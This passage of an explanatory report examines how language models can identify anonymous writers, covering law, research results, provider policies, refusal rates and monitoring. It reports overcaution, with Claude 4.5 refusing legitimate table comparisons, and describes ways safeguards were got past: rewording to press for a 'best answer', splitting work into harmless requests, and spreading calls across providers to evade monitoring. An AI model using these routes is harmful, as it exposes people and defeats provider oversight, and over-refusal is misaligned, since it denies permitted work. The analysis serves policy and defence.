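Those users could object only because the platforms told them. If an agency gives public posts to a model instead, the platform may never find out, nobody has to notify the user, and no judge has to approve. The result is only a lead and may be wrong, but the agency can act on it without going to court. It can watch the person, question an employer, or look for other grounds to obtain the person's records. If a prosecution follows, the defendant may never learn how the investigation began.

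### When do many small observations become a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search. Looking at something in public view normally doesn't count as a search. But under the mosaic theory, a legal version of the idea behind aggregation, many lawful observations can add up to a search because together they reveal what no single one does.

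The theory became prominent through *United States v. Jones*, in which police used a GPS device to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. An appeals court reasoned that a stranger might see any one of the trips but would almost certainly not see all of them. The Supreme Court also ruled against the police in 2012, but the majority did so because officers had physically attached the device to the car. In separate opinions, five justices suggested that long-term tracking could violate privacy even if police never touched the car. One of them, Samuel Alito, observed that cost had once been the main protection against such surveillance, which is the argument for practical obscurity.

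In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though the phone company held them.

This reasoning fits public posts poorly. The majority in *Carpenter* stressed that phones record their location automatically and that people can hardly live without one, whereas quietheron chose to write each post. The phone records were also private, while anyone can read the forum. On the other side, quietheron published facts about trams and fish but never a name, and the driver in *Jones* had also made every trip in public view.

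Critics reject the theory for location data as well. David Sentelle, a judge on the appeals court in *Jones*, argued that if a driver has no right to privacy on one trip, a hundred trips don't create one, because adding zeros always gives zero. His argument is about legal rights, and the fact that each clue in quietheron's posts adds some information can't show that such a right exists.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr raised practical objections in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts would have to decide how long police may watch, which methods count, and whether to combine observations by different agencies. An officer couldn't easily tell when the next observation would require a warrant.

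Drawing that line would be even harder for text. A limit on the number of posts wouldn't protect someone like Kelsey Piper, whom Claude named from 125 words, and it might also stop police from reading thousands of posts that reveal nothing. And when a model identifies a writer using what it learned in training, the police haven't combined any information themselves.

Other American rules leave wide exceptions. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but exempts records relevant to authorized law enforcement. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, lets agencies collect publicly available information about Americans under approved procedures. According to The Spokesman-Review, a 2022 intelligence report found that agencies considered data bought from commercial brokers to be publicly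 available, so they could analyze it without a warrant.

### The European test of identifiability

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organization has to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account factors such as cost, time and available technology.

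The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains this test in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft it adopted for consultation in July. The EDPB takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name, so quietheron's account can be personal data even if nobody knows who quietheron is.

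A method of identifying someone doesn't count legally if it is impossible in practice or takes disproportionate effort. Easier methods can therefore change a text's legal status even if the text itself stays the same. An interview might have been anonymous when finding the speaker took weeks of skilled work, and become personal data once an agent could do it for a few dollars. For this reason, the EDPB recommends rechecking anonymized data from time to time.

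A method of identifying someone may also not count if the law forbids it, but the EDPB takes into account that some people break the law. A promise in a contract is not enough to rule a method out. The draft's list of those who might try to identify someone includes domestic police and intelligence agencies, and foreign intelligence agencies that may not be bound by the same laws. Not every publisher has to consider everyone on the list, but someone who puts interviews on the open web can't easily exclude any of them.

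Facts a model infers about an identifiable person are also personal data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the extra protection for sensitive data covers information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation.

The EDPB also uses inference to test whether a dataset is anonymous. Suppose published interviews show that most electricians in a city are in debt. A reader might guess that quietheron is in debt, even if quietheron never gave an interview. That guess relies on a general pattern, so it doesn't count against the dataset. If the reader could make the guess only because quietheron's own interview was included, the dataset fails that part of the test and needs further analysis.

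A European Commission proposal would narrow the definition of personal data. Under the text reproduced by National Law Review, information would not become personal for an organization that can't itself identify the person merely because a later recipient could. Under the EDPB's stricter draft, data is personal for the sender as well if the sender is likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify the people in it.

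### Testing the rule on Google searches

D'Entremont and colleagues applied these ideas to Google search data in a motivated intruder test, in which a competent team tries to identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

The European Commission had specified how Alphabet must anonymize the data before rivals receive it. Alphabet removes user identifiers and exact times. It drops any query containing a name or other term that too few people have searched for, with the cutoff at 50 signed-in users over 13 months. It also breaks search histories into fragments of at most three related queries, which removes the long linked history that exposed Thelma Arnold, whose AOL searches were all labeled with the same number.

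D'Entremont and colleagues, a team of six, had three weeks, ending on November 9, 2026. They searched six months of data from six countries. They used Google's Gemini model to look for search fragments that fitted a target's profile, such as a conference speaker logging in to their home university during the event.

The team proposed 1,972 matches for its 98,501 targets. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and couldn't settle the other 761.

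| Final check of the matches | People targeted | Confirmed matches | Share of targets identified | Share of proposed matches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 35,516 | 16 | 0.045% | 11.3% |
| None, sent straight to Google | 62,985 | 77 | 0.122% | 5.2% |

The last column leaves out matches that Google couldn't judge at all. The comparison is rough because the two workflows had different targets. Still, removing the human check seems to have led to more people being found, but also to more wrong names.

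The overall rate was 0.094%, well below the 0.47% limit that d'Entremont and colleagues had set for insignificant risk. They based that limit on existing standards and assumed that contracts and audits would discourage attacks. If every unsettled match were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, but they considered that unlikely. Alphabet paid for the study and checked the answers but had no role in its design.

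The result is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could do. The imagined intruder was an analyst at a rival search engine. The team couldn't contact anyone, use paid membership services, target people they knew, or consult another company's search logs. A state might have phone and travel records and informants, and a contract between Alphabet and a rival wouldn't restrain it.

The GDPR doesn't apply to police investigating crimes. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, lets them use personal data only when this is necessary and has a basis in law. They may use sensitive data, such as political opinions, only when strictly necessary. An independent authority supervises them, but to protect an investigation they can delay telling people that they hold their data, or refuse them access to it. National security falls outside EU law, so intelligence agencies are governed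 by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Forums and search companies therefore face stricter rules than these agencies, which are the best equipped to identify the companies' users.

### What governments are known to have done

Governments have used AI to monitor social media, but public evidence rarely shows which models they used or how. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department planned AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders to look for apparent support for Hamas. That program started with people whose names the government already had.

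OpenAI has described attempts that come closer to unmasking. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it reported banning accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities and had asked ChatGPT to help design social media monitoring tools. One user asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and ChatGPT returned only public information.

There is no public record of a government using a language model to identify an anonymous author from their writing. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an agency could do it without serving a subpoena or notifying anyone. American agencies still subpoena platforms for their records, which suggests that they either can't get names by inference or need firmer proof.

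### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also centered on public and purchased data. The department had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

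Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do to Americans' privacy. The government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei wrote that AI could assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". In emails to the department, he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

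The department denied wanting to do this. In a post quoted by AP, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he said was illegal. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance was the responsibility of other agencies, such as the FBI. He told CBS News that the department had offered compromises, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

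The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes Michael complaining in a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people" with its AI. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Michael also wanted permission to process commercial data, including location and browsing histories. If analyzing public posts and purchased records doesn't count as surveillance, the department could do both and still truthfully deny conducting mass surveillance. beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* makes a similar criticism of the official assurances.

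On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions built into Claude, though it didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

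The rulings concern how the government treated a supplier. They don't settle whether it may use a model to profile or identify Americans from public posts.

### Threats, traffickers, dissidents and sources

Governments have good reasons to identify some anonymous writers. Someone may threaten a school from an account on a foreign forum that keeps no records, leaving investigators with little except the text. The case for inferring the author from the text is weaker when an American platform holds the records, because US law lets the platform disclose them voluntarily in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

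Human traffickers may advertise under many names, and foreign influence operations run groups of accounts made to look unrelated. In both cases, knowing which accounts share an operator is useful even without a name. Investigators could use a model to link the accounts, then use the evidence to ask a judge for an order to identify the operator. That would keep a legal check on identifying people, although the linking could still involve innocent people's accounts.

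A government investigating a leak can have a much easier time identifying an anonymous author than an ordinary searcher would. Suppose 40 officials had access to a document that someone passed to a reporter with an unsigned note. Singling out one person in 40 takes only about 5.3 bits, compared with 19.9 for one in a million. The government also has years of emails from every suspect to compare with the note. If the source is one of the 40, the true author is among the candidates, which removes the main cause of wrong names in large searches. The comparison could still point to the wrong official, and the state could then search that official's phone and home.

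Dissidents who have fled abroad may lose the most. A foreign government that wants to know who runs a critical account on an American platform may have no practical way to force the platform to tell it. It can still read the posts and analyze them with a downloadable model that no company can switch off. If the country has no independent courts, a plausible guess about who the writer is may be enough for the government to arrest the writer's relatives.

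## What would a limit on single requests have to catch?

A per-request limit has to stop a model from identifying people who don't want to be found, while allowing harmless requests that may look identical. AI companies already forbid many kinds of surveillance and profiling, but their rules leave gaps, and their models seldom refuse to name an author.

### What providers forbid

Anthropic enforces its usage policy through automatic safeguards, which can block a reply in real time, and a Safeguards Team, which monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user. The current version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the policy bans tracking people without their consent, building or improving surveillance tools, and using Claude to recommend whom the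 police should investigate or charge. It still allows tracking with consent, fraud monitoring, content moderation, journalism and legal research.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives more specific examples. Users may not have an agent monitor people's online activity without notice or consent, or compile profiles based on their sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. They also may not conduct mass surveillance across several sites to contact or target people. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and it doesn't include naming the author of an anonymous text. Having an agent compile quietheron's health and money troubles from two years of posts would clearly break these rules, but asking who wrote one paragraph might not.

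OpenAI's wording has been narrower. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted OpenAI's policy as restricting "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for legal monitoring. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent but allowed exceptions for substantial public benefit.

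The choice between "without consent" and "unauthorized" matters most for governments, because an agency that lawfully reads public posts may have full authority to do so without anyone's consent. Anthropic's earlier wording caused a similar dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* reports that the company used its ban on "domestic surveillance", a term its policy didn't precisely define, to turn down contractors working with federal law enforcement.

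These rules also apply to people who have never dealt with the model's developer. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk, explains that Anthropic's policy covers the customers of any business that builds a product on Claude. A shop whose help chatbot runs on Claude could breach the policy because of what a customer types. A per-request limit would also have to work in such a chatbot, where a message may reach the model with almost no information about its sender.

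### How often models refuse

In the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused most often, but for fewer than 2% of texts. Claude Fable 5.2 also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually citing a lack of evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the harm of naming the wrong person.

The refusal rate depended heavily on how the request reached the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when accessed through the programming tool Claude Code, and for 14 when accessed through the programming interface (API). Desai and colleagues then compared the two routes on 500 Reddit comments and 500 published reviews, using both the plain question and the one that pressed for a best answer.

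| Texts | Question | Refused, API | Refused, Claude Code | Right names, API | Right names, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Plain | 77 | 443 | 157 | 22 |
| Reddit comments | Best answer, even if unsure | 16 | 199 | 181 | 145 |
| Reviews | Plain | 22 | 205 | 128 | 47 |
| Reviews | Best answer, even if unsure | 14 | 268 | 134 | 97 |

The researchers had replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own and switched off its tools, so neither the original instructions nor the tools explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the same model can refuse 15% or 89% of plain questions about Reddit comments, depending on the setup. Desai and colleagues take this as evidence that developers could make models refuse more often. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

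However, a high refusal rate under one wording may not hold under another. When the prompt pressed for a best answer, the number of correct names Claude Code gave for the Reddit comments rose from 22 to 145. The 199 remaining refusals mostly prevented errors. Compared with the API, Claude Code gave 153 fewer wrong names and only 36 fewer correct ones. Such refusals protect people who would be wrongly named more than they protect the people who wrote the comments.

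Models also refused few requests in InferLink, a test by Ko and colleagues in which one person appears in both a named table and an anonymous one. No model refused a request for an ordinary analysis, even when it went on to link that person across the two tables. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 refused 4 of 60 requests and GPT-5 refused 2. When the user named a target, Claude 4.5 refused none and GPT-5 refused 7.

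Five of GPT-5's seven refusals involved clues about times and places. Ko and colleagues suggest that a person's name alongside locations and timestamps looks like tracking, which safety training has taught the model to avoid, while a name alongside shopping habits looks like routine business. If they are right, GPT-5 was reacting to whether a request looked like surveillance, since all 60 requests asked for the same thing.

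### An instruction against linking records

Ko and colleagues also tested a remedy by rerunning the same cases with a standing instruction not to deanonymize anyone or use shared attributes to link the two tables. The agent was also told to refuse requests that implied finding a particular person in the anonymous data and offer statistics about groups instead. The table gives results with and without the instruction, averaged over the three kinds of clue. Task success is scored from 0 to 1.

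| Request | Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Person linked | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Ordinary analysis | Task success | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.77 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Open search | Person linked | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Open search | Task success | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Named target | Person linked | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |
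| Named target | Task success | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The most encouraging result was in ordinary analysis, where Claude 4.5 almost stopped linking people nobody had asked it to find, and its task success fell by only 0.05. A shop that promised its reviewers anonymity could give its agents an instruction like the one tested today.

The drop in Claude 4.5's score from 0.99 to 0.45 for named targets is harder to interpret. The user in those cases had asked the model to make a link, so the refusals partly show the instruction working as intended. But GPT-5 linked about as few people and still scored 0.82, so most of the task could evidently be done without identifying anyone. Ko and colleagues conclude that Claude 4.5 refused too much, including legitimate comparisons of the two tables.

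The instruction described the files the agent should expect, one of named people and one of anonymous people, and the kind of linking to avoid. A provider writing a general limit for all customers can't describe each customer's files. Someone who wants to identify people will also leave the instruction out.

### Four rules and six cases

A provider could base a limit on the user's stated purpose, on what the reply contains, on the number of people involved, or on who is asking. Six invented requests help to compare these rules:

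- A writer pastes in posts from their own pseudonymous account to see whether the model can name them.
- A scholar asks when an unsigned political pamphlet was written.
- A fact-checker has 300 accounts that praise a politician in similar words, and asks which of them share an operator.
- An employer pastes in an anonymous review of the company and asks who wrote it.
- A government agency has one message threatening a school and asks who wrote it.
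- A government agency has a list of 2,000 accounts that criticize it and asks who is behind them.

Suppose a good rule would refuse the employer and the agency with the list, and answer the rest. Not everyone would agree, particularly about the fact-checker and the threat, where naming the wrong person could do serious harm.

The purpose rule allows exposing or profiling someone only for accepted purposes, such as journalism, history, emergencies and checking one's own writing. The output rule bars replies from containing a living private person's name or sensitive attributes, such as their health or politics. The scale rule allows at most ten people per request. The rule about who asks lets only approved users, such as accredited journalists, academics and public agencies, identify people. In the table, all six users tell the truth and put everything into one request.

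| Case | Purpose | Output | Scale | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Answers | Refuses (wrong) | Answers | Refuses (wrong) |
| Scholar | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Fact-checker | Answers | Answers | Refuses (wrong) | Answers |
| Employer | Refuses | Refuses | Answers (wrong) | Refuses |
| Agency, one threat | Answers | Refuses (wrong) | Answers | Answers |
| Agency, list of critics | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers (wrong) |

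The purpose rule gets all of these cases right, but only because everyone in them is honest about their purpose. The employer has an obvious reason to lie and can claim to have written the review, which makes its request identical to the writer's. A rule based only on the request has to treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The agency can likewise describe its list of critics as a list of threats.

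An honest user can also have a purpose that the accepted purposes don't cover. For example, Anthropic's ban on recommending whom the police should investigate could plausibly rule out naming the likely author of the threat to the school.

The output rule doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and it keeps both right and wrong names out of replies. But it also stops writers from checking whether the model would name them. The model could instead report how confident it is that it knows the author. That would be informative with Fable 5.2, because its confident answers were usually right.

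But a reply can identify an author without naming anyone. An employer who has writing samples from 30 employees needs to know only which sample resembles the review. Ordinary attributes can also identify someone. Quietheron's city, trade and hobby are not sensitive in themselves, but combined with sex and age band they narrowed a million people to about five. Even the scholar's request is safe to answer only if the model can tell that the pamphlet's author is long dead. If the pamphlet is from the 1970s, the political and religious clues that help to date it may describe someone still living.

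Under the scale rule, the employer gets an answer because the request covers only one review, even though one review can be enough to get somebody fired. The fact-checker gets no answer because influence campaigns use many accounts. Raising the limit to 500 would let the fact-checker through, but it would also let through an employer who wants to unmask everyone who has reviewed the company. The agency can get around either limit by asking about its critics one at a time.

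A rule based on who is asking fails in the most serious cases, because the same official at the same agency could send both the request about the school threat and the one about the list of critics, and approving the agency would allow both. A court order might distinguish the two requests, but the model would need some way to check that a pasted order is real.

This rule is also absurd for the writer, who has to give a company their real name to prove that the pseudonymous account is theirs before they can find out whether anyone could connect the two.

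Some ways of checking users already exist. Anthropic has verification programs in cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved applicants adjusted safeguards. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes a privacy policy, in force since July 8, 2026, under which users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans may have to supply government identification and biometric data. The change doesn't apply to business subscriptions, which an employer would probably have.

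Combining the rules solves part of the problem. A provider could identify people only for approved agencies and only a few at a time, which would distinguish the threat from the list if someone kept count. No combination distinguishes the writer from an employer who lies. For those two, marking the passages most likely to identify the author and suggesting vaguer wording may work better than either giving a name or refusing. The writer could use the suggestions to revise the text, and the employer would get some hints but no name.

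### When one reply does everything, and when none does

A search engine could not sensibly have refused to show a tram map or a list of fishing clubs to someone trying to identify quietheron. When someone instead submits the posts to a language model and asks for a name, the whole identification happens in one request, which gives the provider a new chance to stop it. On plain questions about Reddit comments, Claude Code gave 86% fewer correct names than the API, which suggests how much refusing such requests can achieve.

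A limit on single requests misses a searcher who divides the work, because each request then contains only an ordinary task. Lermen and colleagues point out that Li's literature searches got past safeguards this way. A stricter rule wouldn't help much, because to block the pieces a provider would have to stop models from summarizing posts, comparing documents and looking up publications, which are among their most common uses.

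An agent run falls between these extremes, because it starts with one instruction and then involves many searches. The limit would have to cover the search queries and the retrieved pages as well as the final reply. When Wen and Li told agents to protect privacy, some set-ups never correctly named anyone, but their searches still retrieved the right person for up to 62% of transcripts. Of all the replies that withheld a name, 58% described details that set the person apart.

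The four routes from text to a name therefore need different controls. A per-request limit works best against naming an author from memory and against direct instructions to an agent to identify one. It is weakest against a pipeline of many calls. When identification arises during ordinary analysis, the limit has to govern what the model does, because nothing in the request shows that it will happen.

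### Why the total matters

Differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about people, shows why approving answers one at a time can fail. Suppose a research group keeps a set of interviews with electricians and lets outsiders ask how many of them are in debt. The group adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can tell whether quietheron was interviewed.

The method compares two versions of the data, *D* with quietheron's interview and *D′* without it. A procedure *M* for answering questions has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

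$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. With ε = 0.5, including quietheron can make any answer at most *e*<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.65 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that quietheron took part could become at most 62% sure after seeing the answer.

Now suppose the group gives ten answers, each with fresh noise and a loss of 0.5. The chance of getting a particular series of answers is the product of the chances of each one, so the factors multiply:

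$$\left(e^{0.5}\right)^{10}=e^{5}\approx 148$$

The guarantee now limits the total loss only to 5, so the person who started at 50% could be up to 99.3% sure. The true loss may be smaller, but the guarantee provides almost no protection, even though every answer met the same standard.

In a simple count of debtors, for example, Quietheron's presence changes the total by at most one. Noise with a typical error of about 2.8 hides that difference well and gives a privacy loss of 0.5. But someone who asks the same question ten times and averages the answers reduces the typical error to about 0.9, which is small enough for a difference of one to start to show.

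A rule that checks only whether the next answer has a privacy loss of 0.5 or less will approve any number of such answers, even though their losses add up. Differential privacy therefore sets a privacy budget, a fixed limit on the total loss, and allows no more answers once it is used up.

The same reasoning applies to a model that will estimate quietheron's city on Monday and occupation on Tuesday. But nobody can calculate a privacy budget for it, because an ordinary free-text reply has no known ε. The provider hasn't added noise calibrated to hide one person's data, so a single reply can reveal everything, and one more harmless-looking fact can complete an identification.

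It is also unclear what removing quietheron's data would mean, because the evidence may be spread over the posts the user supplies, the model's training data, the open web and remarks by other forum members. Much of what a model infers also comes from general knowledge, which differential privacy is designed not to hide. A model trained with a perfect privacy guarantee for every forum user could still associate hook turns with Melbourne.

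A budget also depends on one organization tracking the total. The research group controls its interviews and can refuse an eleventh question. But a person asking about quietheron can use several accounts with several companies, so no company has the full total.

### An absolute ban or case-by-case judgment?

Almost nobody has a good reason to want the names of thousands of strangers who don't want to be identified, so mass identification is a good candidate for a ban with no exceptions. Such a ban doesn't depend on how convincing the user's reason sounds, which matters because a government that wants to identify its critics can always claim a security reason. A company under political pressure can also defend a simple rule more easily than a long series of individual decisions.

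Models have made such a ban more urgent, because a searcher no longer has to read every result. In six of Wen and Li's set-ups with web search, keeping only the names that the model had rated as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Those tests used people with a public presence, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary accounts, but a program could filter a million answers in the same way.

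Some valuable work also involves mass identification. The test of Google's search data targeted almost 100,000 people, and the authorship study asked models to name thousands of anonymous reviewers. An absolute ban would have stopped both projects, and the public would know less about the risk.

A defender of the ban could reply that such work belongs in a separate, supervised service, where company staff review the ethical approval and safeguards. The model everyone uses would never have to decide whether someone claiming to be a privacy researcher is telling the truth. The ban would have exceptions, but users couldn't get them by arguing with the model. Someone would still have to decide how many people count as a mass, and the fact-checker's 300 accounts show that any number will be awkward.

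Case-by-case judgment suits the smaller requests. A person who runs an archive can see at once that the scholar's question is harmless, and a good model may be able to as well. A model can also help without identifying anyone. It could summarize the review for the employer and suggest how to respond to the complaint. For the school threat, it could assess whether the message mentions a time, a place or a weapon, and direct the agency to the platform's emergency procedure. A fixed rule that allows or refuses the whole request would rule out these responses.

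A model's case-by-case judgment has to be reasonably consistent to deserve trust, and the evidence that it is consistent is poor so far. Fable 5.2's refusal rate for the same question differed almost sixfold between the API and Claude Code. Claude 4.5 refused a few open searches but none that named a target, even though naming a target makes the intent to identify someone clearer. A user who is refused can also reword the question or switch to another product. There is therefore a better case for using the model's judgment to help flexibly with harmless requests than for relying on it to stop a determined searcher.

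### Monitoring across requests

Monitoring can address the weakness that the privacy budget exposes. One summary of a stranger's posts is not evidence of misuse, but the roughly 90,000 summaries in the LinkedIn experiment, followed by comparisons between pairs of profiles, would form a recognizable pattern. A provider that tracks requests over time could also notice the agency submitting its critics' writing one person at a time.

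Another advantage of monitoring over refusal is that the response can be gradual. Anthropic's policy provides for warnings and throttling as well as bans. A company could slow down an unusual account and ask for an explanation, which the fact-checker could give.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect this kind of misuse, and their own pipeline supports this view because its calls resemble ordinary business requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million business accounts are identifying people in bulk, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 10,089 alarms, and fewer than one in 100 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A searcher could also do the counting and comparing on their own computer, or divide the calls among several providers, so that no provider's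 records contain the whole pattern.

To check any of those alarms, someone may have to read what the customer wrote, including documents about people who have never used the service. A provider that tracks what each user asks over months also builds the sort of profile that the limit is meant to prevent, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists identity and contact data among the information the company collects, so such a profile may already have a name attached.

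People with a good reason to hide something again have the most to lose. A whistleblower who uses a model to remove identifying clues from a statement has to give it the version that still contains them. If the provider keeps that version to look for misuse, the provider has stronger evidence of the whistleblower's identity than anything the whistleblower will publish.

A provider could in principle monitor less intrusively by recording that an account has submitted profiles of 5,000 different people, deleting the text, and using human review only above a high threshold. This would suit bulk identification, which involves many profiles, and would leave most conversations unread. It wouldn't detect the employer who submits one review, and false alarms would be harder to resolve because the text would be gone.

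Providers can't apply these limits to a model running on someone else's computer. How much that matters depends on the task. Downloadable models seem to be worse at naming an author from memory than the leading models that companies run themselves, although Kimi K3 can recognize some people without searching. Limits on the leading models may therefore offer real protection for now.

The best downloadable models identify people by web search about as well as any others. An intelligence agency with its own servers can use them on its list of critics regardless of what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google decide. An annoyed employer who has only a few minutes to spend is more likely to use the chatbot the company already pays for, and might give up if it refuses.
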